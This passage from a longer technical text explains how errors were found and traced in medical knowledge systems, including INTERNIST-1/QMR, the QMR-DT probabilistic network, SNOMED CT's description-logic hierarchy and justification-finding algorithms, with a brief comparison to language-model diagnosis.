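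Anyone can check one disease's score by hand, but predicting the diagnosis is much more work because it depends on the scores of all the competing diseases and on which disease the program accepts first.

### Nineteen hard cases

The *New England Journal of Medicine* regularly prints a difficult case with the reasoning of an invited expert, the discussant, followed by the pathologists' answer. Miller and colleagues tested the program on cases from 1969, a year they had not used while developing it. The knowledge base contained every major diagnosis in 19 of the 42 cases they reviewed. These 19 patients had 43 major diagnoses in total.

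| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses made | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, the clinicians who had treated the patients found 28, and the discussants found 35. This is impressive for a system of lists and points. In 11 of the program's 18 misses, the clinicians, the discussant or both had also missed the diagnosis. But the selection of cases favored the program. Miller and colleagues estimated that the knowledge base covered 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine, and the program could not diagnose a disease it had no profile for. They concluded that the program was not reliable enough for use with patients.

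Because the profiles were readable, the team could trace each error to its source. Some were ordinary mistakes in the knowledge base, such as a missing finding or a wrong number. The most common kind, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to a disease that had not caused it. For example, one patient had low blood potassium and hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance that occurs in liver disease. Low potassium was on the profile for hepatic encephalopathy because it can help trigger the condition. But the program treated every finding on a profile as explained by the disease, so it never searched for the cause of the low potassium.

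INTERNIST-1 also counted some evidence twice. People with a high level of conjugated bilirubin, a bile pigment, in their blood usually have bilirubin in their urine as well. Both findings are on the profile for alcoholic hepatitis with evoking strength 2, so a patient with both adds 20 points to the disease's score for what is really one abnormality. A reviewer who checked the two lines against the medical literature would approve both, because the error arises only when their points are added together. Similarly, in the museum example, six rules that were each acceptable combined to make a guide dog leave.

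Miller and colleagues proposed fixing this by adding intermediate states, such as "abnormal bilirubin metabolism", between diseases and findings. Pople began to build a successor that used these states. Myers, who had already spent ten years on the profiles, said he did not have another hundred years of work left to fill the new structure. He and Miller kept the old knowledge base and put it on personal computers as Quick Medical Reference, or QMR.

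### From points to probabilities

The points had no definite meaning, so a score of 60 did not tell a physician how likely the disease was. *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base* (Shwe, Middleton and colleagues, 1991) therefore translated the profiles into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and the arrows carry probabilities. The network, QMR-DT, has an upper layer of 534 diseases and a lower layer of 4,040 findings, with 40,740 arrows running from diseases to findings. On average, a disease is linked to 76 findings and a finding to ten diseases.

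A finding with ten possible causes would normally need a probability for every combination of them, which makes 1,024. Shwe and colleagues avoided this with a rule called the noisy-OR. Each disease that is present gets its own independent chance to cause the finding, and the finding is absent only if all of them fail. In symbols,

$$P(f \mid H) = 1-(1-q_0)\prod_{d\in H}(1-q_d)$$

Here H is the set of diseases the patient has, and q_d is the probability that disease d would cause the finding f by itself. The leak, q₀, is the probability that the finding appears without any disease in the network, for example because of a false laboratory result. With this rule, a finding linked to ten diseases requires only ten values of q_d and the leak.

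Most of these numbers came from the old frequencies. A frequency of 1 became a probability of 0.025, and the higher frequencies became 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.985. The prior probability of each disease, before any findings, came from statistics on about 192,000 patients discharged from American hospitals in 1984. For the leaks, one physician on the team judged 44 findings, and the team fitted a straight line relating those judgments to the import numbers. The line accounted for 41% of the variation.

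Shwe and colleagues listed the assumptions behind the network and gave counterexamples to them:

- The network treats diseases as independent of one another, although a badly narrowed aortic valve makes heart failure much more likely.
- It treats findings as independent once the diseases are known. But an overactive parathyroid gland causes both muscle weakness and constipation by raising the calcium in the blood, so a patient with one is more likely to have the other.
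- Every disease is either present or absent, so mild and severe cirrhosis are the same.
- Diseases cause a finding by separate routes, although bone marrow cancer and an overactive parathyroid both weaken the muscles through raised calcium.
- All findings are effects of disease. A history of smoking therefore counts as something that a heart attack causes.

An advantage of stating the assumptions explicitly is that anyone who disagrees with one can see exactly where it enters the model. But none of the five assumptions is recorded on any of the 40,740 individual links, and most of them concern links that are missing. A physician could check and approve every link without noticing that the network has no link from the valve disease to heart failure. QMR recorded relationships of that kind, but the translation left them out, along with the evoking strengths.

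### How one disease explains away another

Probabilities also made the links interact in a way that is easy to miss when reading them. Suppose that diseases A and B occur independently, each affects 1% of patients, each causes a certain finding with probability 0.8, and nothing else causes it. A patient with the finding has about a 50% chance of having A, but that chance falls to about 1.2% if the patient is known to have B.

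The finding occurs in about 1.6% of all patients (0.015936, to be exact). Among patients with A, it occurs slightly more than 80% of the time, because a few of them also have B. So

$$P(A\mid f)=\frac{0.01\times 0.8016}{0.015936}\approx 0.50$$

Now a biopsy confirms B. The finding has probability 0.96 if the patient has both diseases and 0.8 with B alone, which gives

$$P(A\mid f,B)=\frac{0.01\times0.96}{0.01\times0.96+0.99\times0.8}\approx0.012$$

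The probability of A has dropped from 50% to little more than its original 1%, although the biopsy looked only for B and nobody has changed any link involving A. Statisticians call this explaining away. It is correct reasoning, and physicians do it routinely. If the biopsy had ruled out B instead, A would have become certain.

The same thing happens when someone edits the knowledge base. If a contributor adds a third disease that is just as common and causes the finding just as often, A starts at 34% instead of 50%. If the contributor instead gives the finding a leak of 1%, A starts at 31%. Each change is sensible and local, and neither alters the entry for A. But a reader can no longer tell from that entry alone how much the finding counts in favour of A. The reader also needs to know every other cause of the finding, and everything else known about the patient that bears on those causes.

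Absent findings are much easier to follow. If the patient lacks the finding, the noisy-OR multiplies the odds of A and the odds of B each by 0.2. A physician who has only absent findings to consider can work out the odds of each disease separately.

### A million terms for twenty findings

The calculation can be done by hand for two diseases, but 534 diseases can occur in 2⁵³⁴ combinations. Shwe and colleagues calculated that a computer performing 100 billion multiplications a second would need more than 10¹⁴⁴ years to go through them.

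Heckerman (2013), in *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases*, a reissue of a paper from 1989, found a much faster method called Quickscore. It uses the fact that absent findings are easy. The probability that two findings are both present can be rewritten as

$$P(f_1,f_2)=1-P(\bar f_1)-P(\bar f_2)+P(\bar f_1,\bar f_2)$$

where the bar means that the finding is absent. Every term on the right takes only one short calculation per disease. But there is a term for every subset of the findings that are present, so two findings need four terms and 20 findings need 1,048,576. On a Macintosh II, nine findings took less than a minute, and each further finding doubled the work.

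Difficult cases have more than 20 findings. In *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, Jaakkola and Jordan (2011, first published in 1999) used 48 difficult cases with a median of 36 positive findings and a maximum of 61. They estimated that Quickscore would take an average of 50 years per case. Computers are faster now, but Quickscore still has to compute about 69 billion terms for 36 findings and more than two billion billion for 61.

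A faster computer would not make Quickscore's calculation a readable explanation. Quickscore alternately adds and subtracts terms that mostly cancel out, and no single term is a reason for the diagnosis. By contrast, the trace of a Cyc argument may run to 16 pages, but each line is a claim about the world that somebody can accept or reject.

In practice, users of such a network rely on approximations. Shwe and colleagues used random simulation, drawing 40,000 random sets of diseases and giving more weight to those that better accounted for the patient's findings. *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets* (2013), a reissue of a 1991 paper, describes a search for the most probable sets of diseases. The search relies on the observation that sets of more than five or six diseases are almost always too improbable to matter. This method is probably the closest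 to something a physician could follow, because its output can be a short list of rival explanations of the whole case. Jaakkola and Jordan doubted that it would work on their hard cases, which generally involved several diseases.

Their own method, a variational approximation, makes a positive finding behave like an absent one by replacing its true probability with a simpler formula that has a separate factor for each disease. This "delinks" the finding from the network, so that it only raises the prior of each disease it was connected to. The program delinks as many findings as necessary and treats the rest exactly. On the four cases small enough for an exact answer, Quickscore took an average of 27 seconds. The approximation took less than one second with 12 findings treated exactly, and it gave reasonably accurate probabilities for the leading diseases.

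Delinking helps a reader trace the result by producing one factor per finding and disease, which shows how much the finding counts. But the factor depends on an extra number that the program chooses by optimising over all the findings in the case. No physician wrote that number, it isn't in the knowledge base, and it may be different for the next patient with the same finding. Delinking also removes some of the explaining away that the exact network would perform, because confirming B no longer lowers the probability of A through a delinked finding.

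### Finding the number behind a wrong diagnosis

*Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base* (Middleton, Shwe and colleagues, 1991), the second part of the same study, compared QMR-DT with QMR on 23 teaching cases, each with one disease. QMR ranked the correct disease first in 11 cases and QMR-DT in 12. QMR ranked it among the top five in 21 cases and QMR-DT in 18. These differences were not statistically significant. QMR took 5 to 20 seconds per case, while QMR-DT's simulation took an hour and a half.

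Even the simulation's users could not fully predict its results. When the team ran it twice on the same patients, the two sets of probabilities for the top ten diseases usually agreed closely, with an overall correlation of 0.93, but for one heart attack patient the correlation was only 0.61.

Debugging fixed one error unusually cleanly for a complex system. The program gave a man with primary aldosteronism, a disorder of the adrenal glands, exactly zero probability of having it. The team traced this to the hospital statistics, which listed 3,000 discharges for the disease, all of women. The statistics did not count small groups, so the program had set the prior for men to zero, and no amount of evidence can raise a prior of zero. The team entered an estimate of 1,000 men and ran the case again. But they found the error only because a patient happened to have that disease. A simple search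 for zeros among the priors would have found it earlier, along with any others like it. The format made such an audit easy, but nobody had thought to carry one out.

Middleton and colleagues then replaced whole groups of numbers to see which ones mattered. Giving all diseases the same prior made no significant difference. Giving all findings the same tiny leak, 1 in 100,000, made the program significantly worse. In a case of giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries, the correct diagnosis fell from first to 352nd. With so small a leak, the program has to explain every trivial finding with a disease. The leaks were among the roughest estimates in the model, and a physician checking the links between diseases and findings would not have looked at them.

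Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013) report more reassuring results in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, first published in 1996. They added random errors to the probabilities in three networks for liver and bile diseases, with up to 245 nodes. At the mildest setting, a typical error turned a probability of 0.8 into either 0.29 or 0.98. Across 291,200 runs, even large errors only modestly lowered the average probability of the correct diagnosis. Errors in the links did more harm than errors in the priors or leaks. This doesn't contradict the result on uniform leaks, because the random errors were scattered around the original values, whereas the uniform leak discarded those values.

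If this holds generally, people who check such a network can concentrate on whether the right arrows exist and need not argue about whether a frequency is 0.7 or 0.8, which makes an audit far more feasible. However, Henrion and colleagues generated their test patients from the unaltered network, so they measured how far the noisy versions departed from the original, not how well either would do with real patients. They also point out that averages can hide large errors in individual cases. If the right probability is 0.7, a system that gives 1.0 half the time and 0.4 the other half has the same average score as one that always gives 0.7, but the difference would matter a great deal to a physician treating a single patient.

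### Two thousand stored cases

The Pittsburgh team spent about 50 person-years on the profiles, and Miller describes how they checked them. A contributor read 50 to 250 articles on a disease, usually over two to four weeks of full-time work, and included a finding only if two separate groups had observed it in patients. A seminar under Myers then compared the draft with the profiles of similar diseases. If tuberculosis had findings in the urinary tract and a new profile for a fungal infection had none, someone went back to the library to check. This comparison is one of the few checks in any of these systems designed to find omissions.

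Myers then tested each new profile on a textbook case of the disease, and later on harder published cases. When the program got a case wrong, he did what Miller calls an "autopsy on the system" to see whether a gap in the knowledge base had caused the error. The team stored about 2,000 cases over two decades, and every two or three years they reran all the textbook cases to check that later changes had not broken anything.

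Myers did not allow anyone to change a disease profile just to get a case right. Any change had to come from the medical literature. This rule kept the profiles accurate as descriptions of disease, but it left some wrong diagnoses uncorrected, because every entry was correct and the fault was in the scoring.

The team also tested whether profiles depended on who wrote them. Nunzia Giuse, a physician on the project, gave clinical experts at seven distant sites the same 109 articles on perinephric abscess, an infection around the kidney, and a program that guided them through writing a profile. Their profiles were very similar. This is strong evidence for local readability because it suggests that entries mean the same thing to different experts, but the test covered only one disease.

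The knowledge base needed continual maintenance. According to Miller, the findings for a typical disease change by 1–3% a year. A 1995 study by Giuse and colleagues found that the most common changes to QMR were corrected frequencies and new entries, mostly prompted by new evidence. Laboratory findings changed far more often than symptoms. At 2%, a network with 40,740 links would need about 800 changes a year, and each one can shift the probabilities of other diseases that share the finding.

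### From disease profiles to language models

By the 1990s, physicians could buy several programs of this type. In *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems*, Berner and colleagues (1994) tested QMR, Iliad, Meditel and Massachusetts General Hospital's DXplain on 105 difficult cases from real patients. None did best on every measure. Work on such programs continued, and *An open access medical knowledge base for community driven diagnostic decision support* (2019) describes a new prototype that covers more than 2,000 diseases and compares it with existing tools on 117 cases. The prototype and DXplain each ranked the correct diagnosis first in 33% of them.

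Newer systems built on language models score much higher on hard cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a study, published in *Science* in October 2026, in which the company's system MAI-DxO and general physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which also supplied INTERNIST-1's test, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. MAI-DxO's 83% and DXplain's 33% come from different cases under different conditions, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much better MAI-DxO is. Still, a hospital that insisted on readable disease profiles would now have to justify the diagnoses it might miss as a result.

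With QMR, a physician could propose a diagnosis and see which of the patient's findings it explained, which expected findings were missing, and what to look for next. The physician could also look up any entry and compare it with the literature, but could not easily see whether two listed findings were really the same finding, or whether the patient's true disease had no profile in the knowledge base. With QMR-DT, the physician can check the links, the priors and the stated assumptions, and can follow explaining away in a small example, but nobody can check the final sum by hand for a patient with 36 findings.

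A physician can check a language model's diagnosis, questions and tests against the patient and medical knowledge, and can ask the model for reasons. But *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge* notes that these models sometimes give incorrect explanations. Even a plausible reason may not be what produced the answer. Some researchers combine the two approaches. In *Reframing AI for Rare Disease Recognition*, language models write profiles of rare diseases, and two experts grade a sample for accuracy and completeness without knowing each profile's source.

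Myers's stored cases would work just as well for testing MAI-DxO, because the test requires only the right answers, not knowledge of how the system works inside. But when INTERNIST-1 missed a disease, Myers could open that disease's profile, find which line was wrong or missing, and correct it that afternoon, which can't be done with MAI-DxO.

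## SNOMED CT: finding errors in a very large medical ontology

SNOMED CT is a vocabulary for health records, with a code for almost every disease, finding, procedure and body part that a clinician may want to record. Programs use it to work out what kind of thing a code stands for, so that a search for patients with heart disease also finds those whose records contain only the code for an inflamed heart muscle. Unlike INTERNIST-1, SNOMED CT does not diagnose patients.

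*Evaluating lexical similarity and modeling discrepancies in the procedure hierarchy* traces SNOMED CT back to a vocabulary that American pathologists published in 1965. The present version dates from 2002, when SNOMED merged with another set of clinical terms. *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026) reports that SNOMED CT had over 378,000 concepts, 1.39 million names and descriptions, and 1.33 million relationships in December 2025. SNOMED International owns and maintains it. Health services in more than 80 countries use it in patient records, disease registries and programs that advise clinicians.

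### Defining a disease so that a program can place it

Each concept in SNOMED CT is a class, such as "myocarditis" (inflammation of the heart muscle). The editors define classes in a description logic, a type of formal language for stating what belongs to a class. They use a very small one called EL, which offers little more than "and", "some" and "is a kind of". Seyed, Rector and colleagues, in *Representation of Part-Whole Relationships in SNOMED CT*, give an example that looks like this in slightly simplified form:

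$$\text{Carditis} \equiv \text{Inflammation} \sqcap \exists\,\text{site}.\text{HeartStructure}$$

$$\text{Myocarditis} \equiv \text{Inflammation} \sqcap \exists\,\text{site}.\text{MyocardiumStructure}$$

$$\text{MyocardiumStructure} \sqsubseteq \text{HeartStructure}$$

The symbol ⊓ means "and", and ∃ means "some". The first line defines carditis as an inflammation that has some heart structure (a heart or any part of one) as its site. The ≡ makes this a full definition, so anything that fits the description is carditis. The ⊑ in the last line means only "is a kind of".

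A program called a classifier works out that myocarditis is a kind of carditis, so nobody has to enter it. For each class, the program keeps a list of the other classes that class must belong to, starting with those the axioms state directly. It then goes through the definitions repeatedly, adding every class whose conditions are now met, until there is nothing left to add. Myocarditis is an inflammation whose site is a myocardium structure, and therefore a heart structure. This fits the definition of carditis, so the classifier adds carditis to the list for myocarditis.

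Editors used to position each new concept in the hierarchy by hand. In *How should parthood relations be expressed in SNOMED CT?*, Baader, Schulz and colleagues consider the classifier a clear improvement on that. Classification is also fast because EL is so simple, and one classifier processes the whole of SNOMED CT in less than a minute.

The January 2005 release of SNOMED CT had 379,704 axioms, which implied more than five million "is a kind of" links, about 13 per axiom. That is far more than people can read. Someone who spent ten seconds on each link would need seven years of full-time work to read them all, and SNOMED International now publishes a new edition every month.

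EL also has no way to say "not". An editor can't state that no amputation of a finger is an amputation of a hand, so a classifier can infer that finger amputations are hand amputations without contradicting anything. Any set of definitions written in EL would pass a check for contradictions, however absurd the results.

### How losing a finger became losing a hand

A disease of a part is usually a disease of the whole. An injury to a finger is an injury to the hand, and repairing a heart valve is a heart operation. Amputation is an exception, because a patient who loses a finger still has the hand. Seyed and colleagues point out that readers of ordinary medical language use their own knowledge to make this distinction, but a formal definition has to state it.

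EL made this harder because it cannot express that a part of a part is also a part of the whole. To work around this, SNOMED CT used three classes for each body part. For the hand, they are "entire hand", "hand part" (any part of a hand, but not all of it) and "hand structure" (either of these). The classifier can then follow ordinary "is a kind of" links from finger to hand to arm.

Baader and Suntisrivaraporn (2008), in *Debugging Snomed ct Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+*, show in a small model how this went wrong. In words, the model contains these four axioms:

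1. An amputation of a finger is an amputation whose site is a finger structure.
2. An amputation of a hand is an amputation whose site is a hand structure.
3. Every finger structure is a hand part.
4. Every hand part is a hand structure.

Axioms 3 and 4 imply that every finger structure is a hand structure. An amputation of a finger therefore has a hand structure as its site, so it counts as an amputation of a hand under axiom 2. The same reasoning one level up makes it an amputation of the upper limb. A program searching for patients who had lost a hand or an arm would also have returned patients who had lost only a finger.

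All four axioms look reasonable. Axioms 3 and 4 are true, and the model also needs them to conclude, correctly, that an injury to a finger is an injury to the hand. The definitions of the two injuries have the same form as axioms 1 and 2. The mistake is in axiom 2, which should say "entire hand". To notice it, a reader has to remember that "hand structure" includes a single fingertip and ask whether that matters for this operation. Seyed and colleagues note that SNOMED CT used the structure class whenever there was any doubt, so a reviewer would have seen the same wording in many definitions where it was right.

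The real release was much harder to search than the model. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn wanted a justification, a set of axioms that implies the conclusion but would not if any one were removed. Their simplest program, which removed one axiom at a time and tested whether the conclusion still followed, had not finished after 24 hours. A program that tried to discard half of the axioms at once took 26 minutes. They then narrowed the 379,704 axioms to the 57 that the classifier could reach from "amputation of finger", and searching those took half a second. The search found a justification of six axioms, which confirmed that the error came from the three-class encoding. A further test showed that it was the only justification.

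Such short explanations were typical. For 27,477 links that followed from the release, the justifications had seven axioms on average, and the longest had 36. Someone who suspects a link can therefore read the reason for it in a few minutes. But the program can't identify which of the five million links are suspect, and people noticed this one because they knew what an amputation is.

Even with the justification, an editor could easily repair the wrong line. They might open "amputation of finger", the concept in the wrong place, and change "finger structure" to "entire finger". This would have no effect, because an entire finger is also a hand part and therefore a hand structure. The editor has to change the definition of the *hand* amputation, and then do the same for the arm. Deleting axiom 3 would also remove the error, but the classifier would no longer classify an injured finger as an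 injured hand.

Baader, Schulz and colleagues, who include Kent Spackman from the organisation that maintains SNOMED CT, proposed a more thorough repair. It replaces the three classes with a single class for each body part and two relations, "has location" and "has exact location". An added rule passes a location on from part to whole:

$$\text{has-location} \circ \text{proper-part-of} \sqsubseteq \text{has-location}$$

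If an injury is located in a finger, and the finger is part of a hand, the injury is located in the hand. Definitions of amputations use exact locations instead, which this rule does not cover. This requires a more expressive logic than EL, but reasoning in it is still fast. The proposal makes the vocabulary smaller and the intention easier to see. However, an editor who writes "has location" in the definition of a hand amputation will bring back the old error. Existing systems also still used the old classes, and keeping all their links required one more rule, which created a cycle that OWL 2, the standard language for ontologies on the web, does not allow.

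### Heart attacks, diabetes and the arteries of the foot

In *Getting the foot out of the pelvis*, Rector, Brandt and Schneider (2011) reported many errors besides the amputation error. They wanted to use SNOMED CT in two practical projects, so they examined where it placed the concepts in the National Library of Medicine's *CORE Subset*, a selection for the problem lists in patients' records. SNOMED CT classified diabetes as a disease of the abdomen and placed the arteries of the foot in the abdomen. It did not classify myocardial infarction (heart attack) as a kind of ischaemic heart disease, which is heart disease caused by poor blood supply.

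Most of the errors were systematic. The pancreas is in the abdomen, so defining diabetes as a disorder of the pancreas also places it in the abdomen. If a branch of an artery counts as part of that artery, an artery in the foot counts as part of the larger vessel near the pelvis from which it ultimately branches. Heart attack, by contrast, was in the wrong place because its definition was incomplete, so the classifier lacked the information to derive the link.

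Rector and colleagues tested their diagnoses of these errors by changing what they took to be the root cause, rerunning the classifier and checking that the intended links, and only those, changed. This is a strict version of the debugging test, and the diagnoses often passed it. Correcting one root cause usually repaired similar errors elsewhere. They also found that in many cases nobody could have identified the cause without a classifier. Their study took less than three person-months, and they estimated that a small team could check the whole CORE subset in under two years. They still concluded that their own projects could not use the hierarchies without significant changes.

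A clinician might never notice SNOMED CT classifying diabetes as a disease of the abdomen, because the wrong link is several steps above the code on the screen, but software follows every link. In 2011, a search for all patients with ischaemic heart disease that relied on the hierarchy would have missed those whose records said only "myocardial infarction".

Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, measured such effects in the American records of about seven million people. They took 407 missing links and 48 wrong links that experts had confirmed in earlier audits and that were still uncorrected in the September 2023 US edition. For each link, they compared the patients that a search returned with those it should have returned. Some of their examples are:

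| Error in the hierarchy | Patients returned | Patients who should be returned |
|---|---|---|
| Osteoarthritis of the knee missing from arthritis of the knee | 47,552 | 660,907 |
| Spondylosis missing from arthritis of the spine | 197,609 | 945,118 |
| Infected blister of the trunk missing from traumatic blister | 29,808 | 29,885 |
| Closed head injury wrongly under closed head wound | 201,061 | 193,926 |
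| Any finding about thought content wrongly under disturbed thought content | 212,681 | 8 |

The search for knee arthritis found only 7% of the patients it should have, because of one missing link. The blister error made a search miss only 77 of nearly 30,000 patients. Both errors look equally small in the hierarchy, and the difference is visible only in the patient records. Hao and colleagues also report that the effects were statistically significant, but that result was almost guaranteed, because restoring a missing link can add patients to a search and never remove any. The effect sizes in the table are more useful, because SNOMED International could use them to decide what to correct first.

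A researcher who uses a correct hierarchy to select patients may still get the wrong ones. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* warns that a diabetes researcher may or may not want to include diabetes that occurs only in pregnancy, and SNOMED CT's classification may not match that choice.

### What each kind of audit can find

SNOMED International runs more than 200 automated checks before a release. These mainly test whether the files follow the rules for format and structure, so a well-formed definition can pass even if its meaning is wrong. Finding errors of meaning takes other methods, most of which end with an expert reading a list of possible errors.

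The simplest method is to read a sample. In a study by Lee and colleagues, one researcher with over ten years of SNOMED CT experience reviewed 58 concepts for CT scans in the Canadian edition, along with their 174 descriptions and 495 relationships. Of the 58 concepts, 38 had at least one possible problem. The problems were missing links, missing words, inconsistent wording and departures from the editorial rules; none was a plainly false statement. When the study's three researchers independently classified ten of the problems, they all agreed on only six. A reader this careful can notice things that no program looks for, but 58 CT scan concepts from one national edition reveal very little about the other 378,000 concepts.

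Programs can compare the names of concepts with their positions. If "phlebitis of the anterior tibial vein" is not under "phlebitis of tibial vein", the names suggest a missing link, and in 2019 that link was missing. One such method, published earlier by Hao and colleagues, flagged 3,228 possible missing links in the March 2022 edition. A physician checked a random sample of 100 and confirmed 89. If that rate holds, this method alone found nearly 2,900 missing links. But the method depends on how concepts are worded. "Myocardial infarction" and "ischaemic heart disease" have no word in common, so comparing names would probably have missed one of the most important errors of 2011.

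Another approach is to draw a simplified map, called an abstraction network, which groups concepts that use the same kinds of relations, such as all procedures that have a site and a method. Reviewers then concentrate on groups that look odd. *Structural Patterns under X-Rays* finds such groups helpful but notes that they make the origin of a problem hard to locate. It looks instead for recurring patterns in what the editors wrote and counts 852, 92% of them in two branches, clinical findings and procedures. Neither method would be likely to expose the amputation error, because "hand structure" and "entire hand" are values of the same relation, so the right and wrong definitions have the same form.

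Licong Cui and colleagues search for irregular shapes in the hierarchy itself. In a tidy hierarchy, two overlapping classes have one largest shared subclass. *Logical definition-based identification of potential missing concepts in SNOMED CT* gives an exception. "Neoplasm of vulva" and "disorder of Bartholin's gland" (a gland of the vulva) have two largest shared subclasses, one for benign and one for malignant tumours of the gland. This suggests that a class for all tumours of the gland is missing. The two overlapping classes, those shared subclasses and everything between them form what Cui and colleagues call a non-lattice subgraph.

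*Leveraging logical definitions and lexical features to detect missing IS-A relations* counts 234,963 of these subgraphs in the September 2021 US edition, which had 358,356 concepts. That is too many for people to review, so the program also compared definitions and names, which reduced the list to 982 possible missing links. Two earlier audits by Cui and colleagues similarly combined the subgraphs with names, and experts confirmed 59 missing links in the 2015 edition and 185 in the 2017 edition.

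Figures from a related vocabulary, the US National Cancer Institute's thesaurus, suggest how many of these suspected errors are real. In *Enhancing the Quality of Hierarchic Relations in the National Cancer Institute Thesaurus*, the institute's experts confirmed 50 of 136 suggested links between diseases. *Detecting missing IS-A relations in the NCI Thesaurus*, which used an improved version of the method, reports that 29 of 55 were confirmed, and the institute added all 29. The shape of the hierarchy is therefore a useful but weak clue to errors. It can also look perfect when the content is wrong, as it did for the chain of finger, hand and arm amputations.

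These percentages all measure what share of the suspects were real errors. Measuring what share of the real errors were among the suspects would require a complete list of the errors in SNOMED CT, which nobody has. An auditor can therefore show that a release has errors, but has no good way to estimate how many are left.

SNOMED CT does improve. Six audits of editions from 2015 to 2022 had confirmed 812 missing links, and Hao and colleagues found that 368 of them (45%) were in place by September 2023. That is substantial progress for a vocabulary that so many health services have to agree on, but the other 444 links were still missing, some of them after eight years.

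SNOMED International also withdraws concepts and usually records why. By December 2025 it had withdrawn 38,888 concepts as duplicates, 32,800 as ambiguous, and only 2,545 for technical errors. The number of ambiguous concepts is large for a vocabulary meant to give each concept exactly one meaning. These figures leave out most repairs to the hierarchy, because editors normally correct a link without withdrawing the concept, and SNOMED CT includes no reasons for withdrawn relationships.

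### Whether two coders choose the same code

Ambiguity matters most when someone has to choose a code for a patient. Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa and colleagues (2018), in *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT*, had two medically trained people code the same 20 short extracts from clinical documents. Two coding experts then produced a reference version, which divided the text into 231 phrases. Both coders matched the reference exactly on 50 phrases, or 21.6%. On another 17 they agreed with each other but not with the experts, so they chose identical codes for only 29% of the phrases. Their score on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was between 0.37 and 0.64, depending on how strictly the researchers compared the codes, while the usual standard for good agreement is 0.8.

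Professionals often choose different SNOMED CT concepts for the same item. Andrews, Richesson and Krischer, in *Variation of SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts Among Coding Experts*, sent 319 questions and answers from studies of rare diseases to three commercial coding companies. All three chose the same concept in about a third of cases. In a study by Chiang and colleagues, three physicians using the same vocabulary fully agreed on 44% of codes with one search program and 53% with another.

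The disagreements also had causes other than unclear labels. Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues attributed 156 of them to the coders, through carelessness, gaps in medical knowledge or failed searches. One coder read "MVT", an abbreviation for three cancer drugs, as a multivitamin. Only 22 disagreements came from the structure of SNOMED CT and another 22 from confusing synonyms. The coders also had to find a code among hundreds of thousands, which is much harder than reading a single entry and judging whether it is true. Giuse's experts, who wrote disease profiles instead of searching for codes, agreed closely.

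But some of the disagreements show that a label can be easy to read and still leave its meaning unclear. "Malignant lymphoma" appears both as a disease and as a tissue abnormality. One coder recorded a former smoker as "ex-smoker", and the other combined "smoker" with "in the past". These mean the same thing to a person, but a classifier could not connect them because SNOMED CT's definition of "ex-smoker" did not mention time.

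In principle, a program can use a logical vocabulary to repair such differences by working out which codes are equivalent. SNOMED International's *Terminology information model boundary issues* explains that this works for "foot pain", which a program can match to "pain" and "foot" in separate fields, but not yet for two ways of recording a twin pregnancy. Andrews, Patrick and colleagues (2008), in *Comparing Heterogeneous SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts*, tried this approach on codes that differed between coders and still did not get comparable data. In Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues' experiment, logical reasoning could not resolve any of the disagreements.

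Even the word "finger" means different things in different countries. SNOMED CT treats fingers and thumbs as separate kinds of digits of the hand, so a thumb is not a finger. SNOMED International's *Digit of hand* notes that clinicians in Norway and several other countries count five fingers on a hand, including the thumb. A Norwegian doctor who searched for partly dislocated fingers would expect the results to include thumbs, and nothing in the results would show that they were missing.

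## Explaining unexpected conclusions in description-logic ontologies

When someone notices a strange link in SNOMED CT, such as the one that classified the loss of a finger as the loss of a hand, a program can find the few axioms that imply it. The same technique works for other ontologies written in a description logic. In Protégé, an ontology editor, clicking the "?" next to a conclusion lists its justifications.

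Bail, Horridge and colleagues, in *The Justificatory Structure of the NCBO BioPortal Ontologies*, give an exact definition. A set of axioms J is a justification for a conclusion η of an ontology O if

$$J\subseteq O,\qquad J\models\eta,\qquad\text{and}\qquad J'\not\models\eta\ \text{ for every } J'\subsetneq J$$

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". J is a subset of the ontology that entails the conclusion, and no smaller subset of J entails it. In the museum example, the justification for putting Bella out consists of all six rules and the two facts about her.

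A conclusion can have more than one justification. Suppose the museum's ticket office has these axioms:

1. A guide dog is a working animal and a visitor's companion.
2. A working animal needs a ticket.
3. A visitor's companion needs a ticket.

Together, the three axioms entail that every guide dog needs a ticket, which nobody intended. Axioms 1 and 2 are one justification, and axioms 1 and 3 are another. The full set of three is not a justification, because the conclusion would still follow if either axiom 2 or axiom 3 alone were removed.

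The definition depends on new axioms never canceling old conclusions, which is true of description logics but not of Cyc's defaults. A few of Cyc's assertions can support a conclusion that its other assertions override, such as that Fred of Vitoria speaks Spanish at home. In a description logic, a reader who has checked a justification knows that the conclusion follows regardless of the other axioms.

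### Finding one justification, then all of them

Peñaloza (2020), in *Axiom Pinpointing*, describes the one-at-a-time search that was too slow for SNOMED CT. The program removes each axiom in turn and puts it back only if the conclusion no longer follows without it. The axioms left at the end form a justification. With the ticket axioms, the program puts back axiom 1, leaves out axiom 2, and puts back axiom 3, leaving axioms 1 and 3. If it had tried axiom 3 before axiom 2, it would have ended with axioms 1 and 2 instead.

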